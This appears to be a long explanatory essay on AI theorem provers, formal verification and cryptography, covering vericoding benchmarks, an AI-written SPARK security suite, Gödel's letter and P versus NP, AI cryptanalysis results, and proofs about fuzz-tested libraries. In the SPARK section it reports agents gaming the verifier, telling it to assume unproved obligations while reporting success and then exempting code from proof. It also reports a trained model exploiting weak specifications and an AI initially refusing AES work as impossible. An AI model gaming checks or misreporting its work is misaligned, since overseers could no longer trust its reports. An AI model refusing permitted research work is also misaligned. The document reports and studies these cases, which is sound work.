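Even a perfect prover could not determine, for every program, whether it is secure. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, a question known as the *halting problem*. If a checker always gave the right answer, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite, looping for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

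In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result by proving that no procedure can decide any property of what programs compute, unless the property holds for every program or for none (*Rice's theorem*). This includes security. If we add a last line that empties a customer's gift card to any harmless program *P*, the combined program violates its specification exactly when *P* stops. Anyone who could always tell whether a program was secure could therefore solve the halting problem.

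These theorems are about computers with unlimited memory. *Provably safe systems* points out that real computers have a finite number of states, and argues that if a safety property of such a machine has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This is right in principle, because someone could check every state in turn. But a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so a secure program may have no proof short enough to write down.

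A defender who can choose the program needs only one that does the job and has a manageable proof. They can discard any design that the prover fails to settle, even if it is secure. People who analyse existing software, whether to attack or protect it, can't swap it for a program that is easier to analyse.

The usual way to avoid undecidable questions is to write programs in a more restrictive style. Rocq, for example, normally accepts only *total* functions, which finish on every input. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, tested the limits of this style by having an AI agent write an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for the 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V processor design. An interpreter is a good test because it may have to run any program, including one that never stops.

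The agent put the core of the interpreter into a function that carries out a single instruction and always finishes. It then proved statements about that step, such as that if the simulated processor has 32 registers (its small built-in stores for numbers) before an instruction, it has 32 afterwards. It follows that the processor still has 32 registers after any number of instructions. This holds whether or not the program being run ever ends, so the proof doesn't require solving the halting problem.

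The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, finished the whole job in less than 30 minutes. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, which a tool converted into 2,848 lines of C++. When Fang and Xiong fuzzed the finished program with 98.2 million inputs over 12 hours, it never crashed or froze. The proofs don't cover the conversion tool or the ordinary C++ code that handles input and output. Fang and Xiong also gave the agent 30 minutes with Dafny, a language whose verifier relies on automatic solvers, but it didn't finish. They suggest that Rocq helped by showing the agent exactly what it still had to prove, whereas Dafny's solvers often just timed out.

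### Writing the code and the proof together

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) coined the word *vericoding* for a task in which an AI model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The name plays on "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from a loose description, without a proof. If the model gets stuck on the proof, it may change the program to make the proof easier.

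The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. In 2025 nine models together solved 82% of the usable tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which adds proofs to the Rust programming language, and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. Most tasks call for fewer than 100 lines of code, and for most of them the models had only five attempts. Bursuc and colleagues also ran an older test in which the models had to complete proofs about existing Dafny programs. The best score on that test rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later, when the models together scored 96%.

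Those vericoding scores are now out of date. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, May 2026) retested 423 of the Lean tasks, chosen for the quality of their specifications. The best model of 2025 had solved 22.5% of them. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% under the original rules, so changing the model alone made little difference. When Yao also let it reason before answering, refer to its earlier attempts and search Lean's library of mathematics, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty.

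The hardest group of tasks involved programs that do arithmetic on very large numbers, of the kind used in cryptography. GPT-5.4 solved 12 of the 62 tasks within ten calls, 20 within twenty and 42 within thirty. A defender who gave up after twenty calls would have concluded that the prover couldn't solve most of them.

Lean programs usually compute new values without altering old ones, but most everyday software changes its variables in place, which makes proofs more awkward. *WybeCoder* (2026) presents a system for writing and verifying this second kind of program in Lean. Combining automatic solvers with model-written proofs raised its score on one set of tasks from 15% to 55% at small budgets. Small tasks may not need a large model. A post on an Ada programming forum, *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, reports that a model with 30 billion parameters solved 25 of 26 tasks on the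 poster's desktop computer.

If being free to choose the program is such an advantage, vericoding should be easier than proving things about someone else's code. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vero*. They translated 43 software projects, with 2,705 specifications in total, into Lean and gave AI agents 90 minutes for each. In one version the agents received the code and had to prove it correct, and in the other they had to write the code as well.

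The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, completed 25 projects when given the code and 27 when it wrote its own. Two of the other three agents did worse when they had to write the code, and the third did equally well. Together, the four agents completed 43 projects with supplied code and 39 without, so the extra writing slightly outweighed any benefit from choosing what to write.

The freedom to replace the original code did help in five cases, where an agent swapped a complicated algorithm for a simpler one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. The simpler programs were less efficient, so a defender may have to give up some speed to get a proof.

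Usually, though, the agents settled on their code early, and when they got stuck on a proof they kept working on it rather than changing the program. A human expert would often redesign the code instead, and later models may learn to do the same. Ye and colleagues also found support for reusable libraries, since in 80 of the 82 completed runs the agent proved at least one helper theorem that it used for several specifications.

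The agents in *Vero* could also submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, or that specifications contradicted each other. A defender with such a proof is in the same position as one whose counterexample loop has run out of designs, and needs to change the requirements. While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues used such proofs to find errors in their specifications and code that human reviewers had missed.

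Agents have also become very good at proving individual statements about some existing code. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested them on 100 unproved statements from 11 Lean projects. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex proved between 93 and 100 of these without special tools, depending on the model. With Lwin's system for checking and reviewing proofs, Codex proved all 100 for $62. However, people had written those projects in Lean so that they could prove things about them. Proving things about an old C program whose author never thought about proofs is likely to be harder.

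An AI system that can choose the program may choose one that meets the specification without doing what anyone wanted. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model by rewarding it whenever the Dafny verifier accepted its work, and its score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of the gain depended on loopholes in weak specifications. The problem can be worse when the model writes the specification too. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a system whose programs passed the verifier 99.1% of the time on simple tasks, but only 1.9% of the programs that passed had a proof tied to a separately defined specification.

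### Security software in Ada

Benchmark tasks are mostly small or simplified, but *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) describes a much larger project. Tobias Philipp, of the German company secunet, had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proofs. The software included encryption routines, a secure chat client and programs for three common network protocols: TLS, which protects web connections; SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers; and IKEv2, which sets up private networks.

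The agents' process closely resembled the counterexample loop. An agent wrote tests, a specification and code, then ran the verifier GNATprove. GNATprove turns each potential error and each written requirement into a *proof obligation*, a statement that must be proved before the code counts as verified. For example, if a program reads the tenth item of a list, the obligation is to prove that the list has at least ten items. When GNATprove could not prove an obligation, it reported the problem, often with a counterexample, and the agent tried again. Philipp gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs for the agents' programs.

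The finished collection has about 78,000 lines of code. GNATprove's solvers proved nearly all of its 49,280 obligations, and the agents wrote proofs in Isabelle, another system, for the few that the solvers could not prove. About a tenth of the obligations, 5,039, came from a data structure that a human had written. Philipp also ran 1,600 tests.

These totals cover very different kinds of guarantee:

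| Part of the software | What was proved | What was left unproved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519 (established cryptography) | It computes the intended function | That its timing leaks no secrets |
| Cryptography meant to resist quantum computers | No crashes, overflows or reads outside memory | That it computes the intended function |
| TLS, SSH and IKEv2 | The same absence of run-time errors | That the programs follow the protocols, and that the protocols are secure |
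| Random numbers and network connections | Only that the rest of the program uses them as agreed | The code itself |
| Compiler | Nothing | That it translates the verified code correctly |

Proving that a program has no run-time errors is valuable by itself, because it rules out attacks like the one on the buffer program. But it doesn't show that the program does the right thing, and the proofs missed two of the agents' mistakes. One was in an agent's code for FrodoKEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent wrote a step that was correct only for the smallest. The official test cases for the larger sizes exposed the error.

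The other mistake was in the SSH program. Each side calculates its encryption keys by scrambling several values together in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. When the program connected to OpenSSH, the standard implementation, the opening exchange succeeded because it does not depend on those keys, but the first encrypted message failed. If Philipp had tested the agent's program only against a copy of itself, both ends would have calculated the same wrong keys and the connection would have worked. GNATprove did not report the mistake because the specification did not include the correct order.

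The agents also cheated. Early on, one could not prove some obligations, so it inserted commands telling GNATprove to assume them, and then reported success. Philipp caught this in review and forbade it. The agent then began marking sections of code as outside SPARK, which exempts them from proof. Philipp could not ban that completely, because code that handles network connections has a legitimate reason to be outside SPARK, so a person still had to check each case.

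Philipp added automatic timing tests to the loop. An encryption routine that takes slightly longer for some keys than for others can reveal the key to someone who measures the time, even if its output is correct. The tests look for such differences, but they can miss leaks that a proof would rule out. The loop did not automatically check the security of the protocols themselves. Philipp proposes adding Tamarin, a prover designed for this, as the next step.

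Three of the programs together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in fees for the AI models. Philipp estimates that a junior developer needed six weeks, or about 240 hours, to write a comparable version of FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors, while the agent's version took about six hours of supervision. The agent's version therefore took about one-fortieth of the human time, or about one-twentieth after allowing for review and for preparing the agent's instructions. This is a single comparison, and neither version came with a proof that it computed the right function.

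## Would a strong enough prover break encryption?

Philipp's verified encryption routines compute the functions they are meant to compute, but nobody has proved that those functions keep data secret. Almost all modern encryption relies on some mathematical problem taking too long to solve. Theorem provers solve mathematical problems, so a prover that was fast on every problem would break nearly all of this encryption. In 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel asked whether such a machine could exist, before computer scientists had a name for the question.

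### Gödel's letter

Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, imagined a machine that receives a statement and a number *n* and decides whether the statement has a proof at most *n* symbols long. The length limit avoids the undecidability that Turing found, because the machine could write out every string of up to *n* symbols and check each one. But with 50 possible symbols, there are about 98 quadrillion strings of ten symbols. Gödel wanted to know how much faster than this a machine could be. If its running time grew only in proportion to *n*, or to *n*², the machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. They could choose an *n* so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further.

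The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, notes that it can be seen as the first formulation of the *P versus NP* problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Sudoku, generalised to grids of any size, is in NP because checking a completed grid is quick. The open question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

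Gödel's problem is in NP because a proof checker can check a proof quickly. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. If a sudoku has a solution, the statement "this sudoku has a solution" has a short proof, which is to write down the solution and check every row, column and box. If it has no solution, the statement is false and has no proof. A machine that could quickly tell whether short proofs exist could therefore also tell whether a sudoku has a solution, and the same argument works for every problem in NP. So a polynomial-time version of Gödel's machine exists if and only if P = NP.

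### Breaking a key with five questions

In *public-key encryption*, the recipient publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps a private key for decrypting them. In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, the public key contains a number *N* that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key.

Suppose a café uses the toy value *N* = 3,233. The smaller prime is at most 56, since 57² is more than 3,233. An attacker with Gödel's machine can ask whether these statements have short proofs:

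| Statement | Answer | Where the smaller prime must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,233 has a factor from 2 to 29 | No | 30 to 56 |
| 3,233 has a factor from 30 to 43 | No | 44 to 56 |
| 3,233 has a factor from 44 to 50 | No | 51 to 56 |
| 3,233 has a factor from 51 to 53 | Yes | 51 to 53 |
| 3,233 has a factor from 51 to 52 | No | 53 |

The primes are 53 and 61. A typical real key has 2,048 bits, so each prime has about 1,024 bits and the attacker needs about a thousand questions.

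The attacker can use the halving search from the buffer program, but with Gödel's machine to determine whether there is a short proof that something in a region works. If there isn't, the attacker can discard the region, even if there is also no short proof that the region is harmless. Scattering the bad values with SHA-256 would therefore no longer stop the search.

Other public-key systems would fail in a similar way. Each has a quick program that turns a random secret into a public key, so the attacker can ask the prover whether any secret beginning with 0 produces that public key, then ask about the next bit, and so on. *Digital signatures* are numbers that only the signer should be able to produce but anyone can check with the signer's public key. Computers use them to recognise genuine software updates. An attacker could write a malicious update and work out a valid signature for it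 bit by bit. *Symmetric ciphers* such as AES, in which both sides share one key, would also fail once the attacker had a few messages in both plain and encrypted form.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. If the machine needed *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, P would equal NP, but encryption would be as safe as before. An attack would need a running time closer to the *n* or *n*² in Gödel's letter.

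### What would survive

Some protections don't depend on any problem being hard. The best known is the *one-time pad*. Suppose a manager wants to send a branch the code for its safe, 4821, and they already share a pad of random digits, 7350. The manager adds each pair of digits, drops any tens, and sends 1171. An eavesdropper can't tell whether the code is 4821, 0000 (with the pad 1171) or 9999 (with the pad 2282). Every possible code fits exactly one pad, and all the pads were equally likely, so even Gödel's machine could not work out which code the manager sent.

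The pad must be as long as the message, and the two sides must exchange it secretly in advance and never reuse it. That makes it impractical for buying from a website for the first time. *Secret sharing* would also survive. It splits a secret among several people so that any group below a chosen size learns nothing about it. Authentication codes that use a fresh secret key for each message would survive too, as would a bank's rule that locks a card after three wrong PIN guesses.

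Proofs about ordinary code would also survive, and defenders would find them much more easily. A fast machine could quickly check whether any attack works against a given design. Because that check is quick, finding a design that passes it is another problem in NP, which the machine could also solve. This works if the designs and attacks have limited size and the programs finish quickly. In Gödel's limiting case, then, the machine would help defenders more with flaws in code but attackers more with encryption.

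### Why a superhuman prover isn't Gödel's machine

Gödel's machine has to be fast on every statement, but a superhuman prover only has to beat people on the statements they try to prove. Those statements usually have some structure to exploit, whereas keys are chosen at random to avoid it. There is no theory of the particular 2,048-bit number in someone's public key, so even a prover that has settled the Riemann hypothesis may be unable to deduce anything useful about it.

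Speed alone doesn't help much either. AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10 billion billion years to try them all. A computer a million times faster would still need about 10 trillion years.

A prover could also break a cipher by discovering a method that makes the long search unnecessary. A single discovery, such as a faster way to factor large numbers, would work on every RSA key. Mathematicians look for results of this kind and occasionally find them, and an AI could find one without being nearly as powerful as Gödel's machine.

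### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, although AI had settled some related questions. One was the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the claim that solving SAT problems takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). OpenAI refuted it on 26 October with an algorithm that is faster on large enough problems. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm just tries every possibility on any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem large enough to benefit.

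In November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October result. He raised it to 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

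Such a proof would rule out a polynomial-time version of Gödel's machine, but it wouldn't show that any cipher is secure. It would mean only that every fast method fails on some problems, whereas a cipher needs almost every random key to be hard to find. Factoring could be easy even if P ≠ NP, because nobody has shown that it is among the hardest problems in NP. The theorem would also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so it might imply nothing about 2,048-bit keys.

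Public-key encryption also needs a problem that is hard for everyone except the person who holds the private key. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green mentions "Minicrypt", Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which P ≠ NP and symmetric ciphers work, but public-key encryption is impossible.

### What AI has found so far

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported the first substantial attacks by an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the mathematics of ciphers. A year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ones. Most of the July targets were deliberately weakened. AES-128, for example, repeats a scrambling step 10 times, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. By December the published record looked like this:

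| Target | Best earlier attack | AI's attack | Effect on deployed systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK-256, the smallest version of a proposed signature scheme | 2⁶⁴ operations | 2³⁸ operations | None, as HAWK was only a candidate standard |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster, but still needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages | None |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁸⁶ operations and 2⁹⁸ message pairs | Under an hour on a desktop computer, with fewer than 2³⁰ messages | None |
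| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | 2⁹⁰ decryptions and over 2⁷⁰ message pairs | Practical recovery of the key | None |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, standards meant to resist quantum computers | Far too slow to be practical | Faster only for much larger versions | None at present |
| Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Yes, but no immediate threat, according to the companies |

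The HAWK result came closest to mattering before December. At a million operations a second, the earlier attack on HAWK-256 would take 585,000 years and the new one about three days. HAWK hides its key in a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Researchers had proved that quickly finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but they didn't know whether one could be found. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Mythos found such a symmetry, in work that took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

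Anthropic describes this as halving the key's strength, but the larger versions may have lost less. Aumasson (2026) estimates in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that HAWK-512 has at most 108 bits of security, and speculatively as few as 81, instead of the intended 128. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so HAWK-512 remains impractical to attack.

Claude at first refused to work on AES on the grounds that an improvement was impossible, and a researcher had to keep prompting it. Finding the attack took about a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, because nobody can run an attack that needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages. The LEA and HAWK attacks were much easier to trust because people could run them on small cases and see that they recovered keys.

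Aumasson suggests that the failure to find a stronger attack on AES may be more significant than the attack itself. Green argues that symmetric ciphers should hold up because their designers make them deliberately messy and can keep adding layers. Public-key systems, by contrast, need a neat mathematical structure, and people have found only a handful that work. Few people have studied those structures closely, so AI has plenty left to find.

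In November Anthropic released a quantum attack on the kind of lattice used by ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards that companies are adopting to replace RSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, explains in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) why the attack does not break either standard. The attack improves relative to older ones as each building block of the lattice grows, but the standards fix the block size at 256 and add more blocks when they need more security. Even against the smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

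CIRG expects others to improve the attack but doesn't know whether it will ever become practical. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. Three papers released with the attack strengthened the case for a slower alternative, lattices without the special structure, so the research also helped defenders choose a fallback.

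The December finding is more serious, though very little about it is public. OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", but they don't affect the official post-quantum standards. Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026) notes that the companies haven't named the algorithms, the cost of an attack or whether it needs a quantum computer. A source told the security expert Bruce Schneier that someone had broken P-256, a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography, but Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" in different ways.

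### Proofs that depend on an assumption

Cryptographers can't prove that most ciphers are secure, so they prove the weaker claim that a scheme is secure if a particular problem is hard. A *stream cipher*, for example, stretches a short key into a long string of random-looking digits and uses them like a one-time pad.

The proof uses a game in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives one of them encrypted, and guesses which it was. With a true one-time pad, the attacker is right exactly half the time. If the attacker were right 60% of the time with the stretched key, anyone could use the attacker to test whether a string of digits is truly random. They would play the game with the string as the pad and answer "not random" whenever the attacker guessed correctly. The test would give that answer 50% of the time for random strings and 60% of the time for stretched keys. So if no practical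 test can tell the two kinds of string apart, no practical attacker can do noticeably better than guessing.

Proofs about real schemes use a series of many such games, each slightly different from the last, and show that the attacker's chances barely change at each step. Checking the steps by machine takes a lot of work. More than ten experts spent one or two years doing this for ML-KEM.

*ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does much of this work in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant designed for such games. A cryptographer first writes the scheme, the definition of security and the assumptions. An AI agent called the decomposer then invents the intermediate games and breaks the theorem into smaller statements, or *lemmas*. Other agents try to prove the lemmas, and if an attempt fails, the decomposer can split that lemma or change the plan. The decomposer may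 not alter the final theorem or add assumptions, which prevents the kind of cheating that Philipp's agents tried.

Ma and colleagues had noticed two mistakes that made agents fail. Agents often replaced a call to a procedure with the code inside it, which looked like progress but made lemmas about the procedure unusable. They also got the form of the right lemma slightly wrong and dropped it after a few rejected attempts. ShannonProver therefore includes an ordinary program that lists the lemmas that fit at each step and fills in the routine details. Another program manages several attempts in parallel, starts fresh agents when one gets stuck, abandons attempts that fall far behind and records dead ends so that other agents don't repeat them.

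Using Claude Opus 4.8, the system proved the security of ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard encryption scheme, in about 5 hours. Ma and colleagues estimate from the size of the original proof that experts took a few months to write it. The proof for MEE-CBC, another standardised scheme, took the system 2 hours, compared with a few person-weeks for experts. Experts had already proved both theorems, so these times may not carry over to new designs.

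Such proofs would help with one common kind of failure, in which a design is flawed even if the hard problem it relies on remains hard. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures of this kind in eight published designs. One was a commitment scheme, which should commit its user to a single message but could be opened to show any message. A machine-checked proof could expose many such errors if its definitions were right. It could not have exposed the weaknesses announced in December, which lie in the mathematics that such proofs assume.

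### When an assumption fails

When a problem thought to be hard turns out to be easy, defenders lose much more than attackers. Every theorem of the form "if this problem is hard, the scheme is secure" remains true but no longer shows that the scheme is secure, and a single discovery is enough to make every system that relies on the problem vulnerable.

Replacing the encryption also comes too late for messages an attacker has already recorded. Suppose a clinic sends records that must stay private for 20 years, and takes 3 years to switch to a new scheme. If an attacker can break the old scheme after 5 years, the switch protects new records, but everything the clinic sent in the first 3 years becomes readable 15 to 18 years too early. The US National Security Agency believes adversaries are probably already collecting encrypted data to read later. Signatures are less exposed, because forging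 one is pointless once everyone has stopped accepting the old scheme.

OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now intend to do it in the first half of 2027. Organisations with less money and older equipment will probably take longer. The two companies found the weaknesses separately, so other laboratories may well find them too. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. This limits what OpenAI discovers, but others can still work on those problems.

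Defenders are lucky that these discoveries came while much of the world was already replacing its public-key cryptography. CIRG recommends continuing the replacement, making each scheme easy to swap out, and using hybrids that combine two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had a 5% chance of failing in the next decade and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 400. Combining two lattice schemes would give much less protection, because a single discovery about lattices could break them both.

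## What have AI provers proved about real software, and at what cost?

Most attackers can get in through ordinary programming mistakes, without breaking encryption. Proofs can rule out whole classes of these mistakes, but until recently hardly anyone could afford such proofs. The usual example is seL4, the core (or *kernel*) of an operating system, which controls what every other program may read, write and run. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and 435 lines of verified code per person-year. The median for well-known projects is higher, at about 2,558 lines per person-year, according to *lf-lean*, a report from Theorem, a start-up that builds AI for verification.

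### Proving seL4 by hand and by machine

The seL4 proof consists of about 20,000 theorems and lemmas. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Programs running on seL4 hold *capabilities*, tokens that let them use particular parts of the computer. According to the theorem, if the kernel's memory contains no *dangling pointers* (addresses that no longer lead to what the kernel expects to find there), it will still contain none after the kernel swaps two valid capabilities. Experts proved this in three short steps, using lemmas and tools they had already built.

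Until recently, language models were bad at such proofs. GPT-4 proved only 20% of one set of seL4 theorems, although nearly 40% of the set had one-line proofs. In a test by He and colleagues, two much newer models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both failed to prove the capability theorem. They misused seL4's special tools and cited lemmas that don't exist, and several rounds of error messages didn't help.

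He and colleagues had more success with small models trained on individual steps from existing proofs. A model suggests the next step, the proof assistant Isabelle carries it out, and other programs search for counterexamples to whatever remains to be proved. If they find one, that line of proof cannot succeed, so the search drops it. Attackers can prune inputs in the same way, as described earlier. The system proved up to 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in the test.

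People had already chosen the theorems and supplied the lemmas, so the system could not necessarily have done 77.6% of the original work. When experts worked with it, they spent about 80% less effort writing proofs. Even if the seL4 team had spent all 20 person-years writing proofs, an 80% reduction would leave four, and the team also had to write the specifications.

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would completely change the economics of formal verification, and that he would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handmade code "with all its artisanal bugs". The first large tests of this prediction came in October and November 2026, on software that people had already written.

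### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

To prove that a program is secure, someone must first define precisely what "secure" means for it. This takes skill, and doing it by hand for a hundred libraries would take a long time. Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of this work by starting from tests that programmers had already written for OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

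A fuzz test has an *entry point*, a small piece of code that takes a block of bytes and passes it to the library. For a library that displays pictures, the entry point might treat the bytes as a picture file. The fuzzer calls the entry point with one block after another and watches for failures. Whoever wrote the test has therefore already written a kind of specification that the library must not fail on any block of bytes.

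OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the two companies turned such tests into theorems:

1. Compile the library and its fuzz test into machine code.
2. Convert the test automatically into a formal specification covering every input up to a fixed size.
3. Have Claude prove in Rocq that the compiled program meets the specification.
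4. If the attempt exposes a bug, have Claude prepare a fix.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes theorems that a program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed *assertion*. An assertion is a check written into the code that stops the program if the check fails. Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points in 123 libraries.

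With assertions, a no-crash theorem can cover more than crashes. Suppose the café's programmer writes a fuzz test that reads two balances and an amount from the fuzzer's bytes, makes the transfer, and asserts that the friend's balance hasn't gone down. A fuzzer would try some of the 70 trillion cases, while the theorem covers all of them. The theorem is false for the original program because a customer can type −1,000. Without the assertion, the theorem would show only that the program never crashes, and a thief could still empty the card.

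The theorems cover an enormous number of inputs. The number of different files under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. Theorem, which had already worked on this problem in 2025, describes a method that combines proof with testing so that the computing needed grows with the logarithm of a bug's rarity, as in the halving search.

### Why the proofs are so long

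Claude's proofs are about compiled code for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. Because the proofs are about the compiler's output, they also cover any errors it introduced while translating the program. Philipp's SPARK project, by contrast, had to rely on the compiler being correct. As OpenNET points out, working on compiled code also means the libraries' developers don't have to rewrite anything in a language designed for verification.

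The disadvantage is that the proofs are long. "Copy *n* bytes into the buffer" is one line of C, but the processor carries it out as a loop that reads a byte, stores it, advances both addresses by one, and repeats if any bytes are left. A proof has to track where each number is and show that each store writes inside the buffer and changes nothing else. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The total came to about 180 million lines.

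According to press coverage of the study, the fuzz test for cJSON, a small library that reads the common data format JSON, involves 391 lines of C, and its proof has about 630,000 lines. That is roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of C, or 70 times the ratio for seL4, though seL4's original proof was about the C code rather than the compiled program. AI-written proofs also tend to be longer than necessary, as the Fermat proof probably is.

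The length of a proof is a poor measure of how much human work it replaces. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that pace 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years, but nobody working by hand would write a proof that long. The amount of code verified is a better measure. At the seL4 team's pace, verifying 391 lines of C would take one person about eleven months, and at the median pace in Theorem's survey it would take about eight weeks. Even these figures overstate the human work the AI replaced, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification says, which is much harder than proving that it doesn't crash.

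### The bugs that got in the way

A prover can't prove that a program never crashes if it sometimes does. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. Some were logic errors and others were vulnerabilities, including a buffer overflow triggered by certain inputs to libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The overflow is now listed publicly as CVE-2026-56132.

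Claude found these bugs much as the café's programmer found the £320 card, by following up a step that failed. Fuzzing gives no such hint. If a fuzzer runs for a year without finding anything, the programmer doesn't know whether the code is safe or the fuzzer has been trying the wrong inputs. Many of these libraries had already been fuzzed.

The defender also gets more from a repair made this way. Once Claude had fixed a library's bugs and completed the proof, no input under the size limit could make the proved entry point fail, at least in the modelled machine. After fixing a bug found by a fuzzer, the defender still doesn't know how many remain.

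### Proving that a program gives the right answer

A program that never crashes may still give wrong results. A JSON library that read every number as 7 would satisfy the no-crash theorem unless one of the test's assertions caught the mistake. In two further projects, Claude proved that code does what it should.

OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for handling zlib, a widely used format for compressed data, conforms to RFC 1950. This internet standard defines the format, so a detailed description of correct behaviour already existed.

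The other was an interpreter for part of the Python programming language. The difficulty was defining "correct", because Python has no precise written definition. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that, in practice, Python is whatever the standard interpreter, CPython, does. Claude wrote a new interpreter in Rust and used the Verus verifier to prove that it follows a formal account of CPython's behaviour.

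That account could have been wrong, and no proof about the new interpreter would have revealed the error. The researchers therefore ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters, which agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 0.05%, or about 850 programs, involved known edge cases. The aim was to replace testing with proof, but the researchers still needed testing to check the specification.

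### What the October proofs leave out

The theorems describe a simplified computer, and OpenNET lists three risks outside them:

- *Several threads.* A thread is a part of a program that runs at the same time as other parts. If two threads of the café's program each check a £10 balance before either subtracts anything, a customer can spend the same £10 twice. The proofs don't cover interactions like this.
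- *Dynamic linking.* A statically linked program contains its own copy of every library it uses, so a proof can cover all of it. A dynamically linked program looks for shared copies when it starts, and it may find a different version on each computer.
- *Misbehaving hardware.* The proofs assume that the processor and memory work exactly as the model describes.

The theorems also cover only the code that the fuzz tests reach, through about two entry points per library. An attacker who could reach a function that those entry points never call could still look for bugs there.

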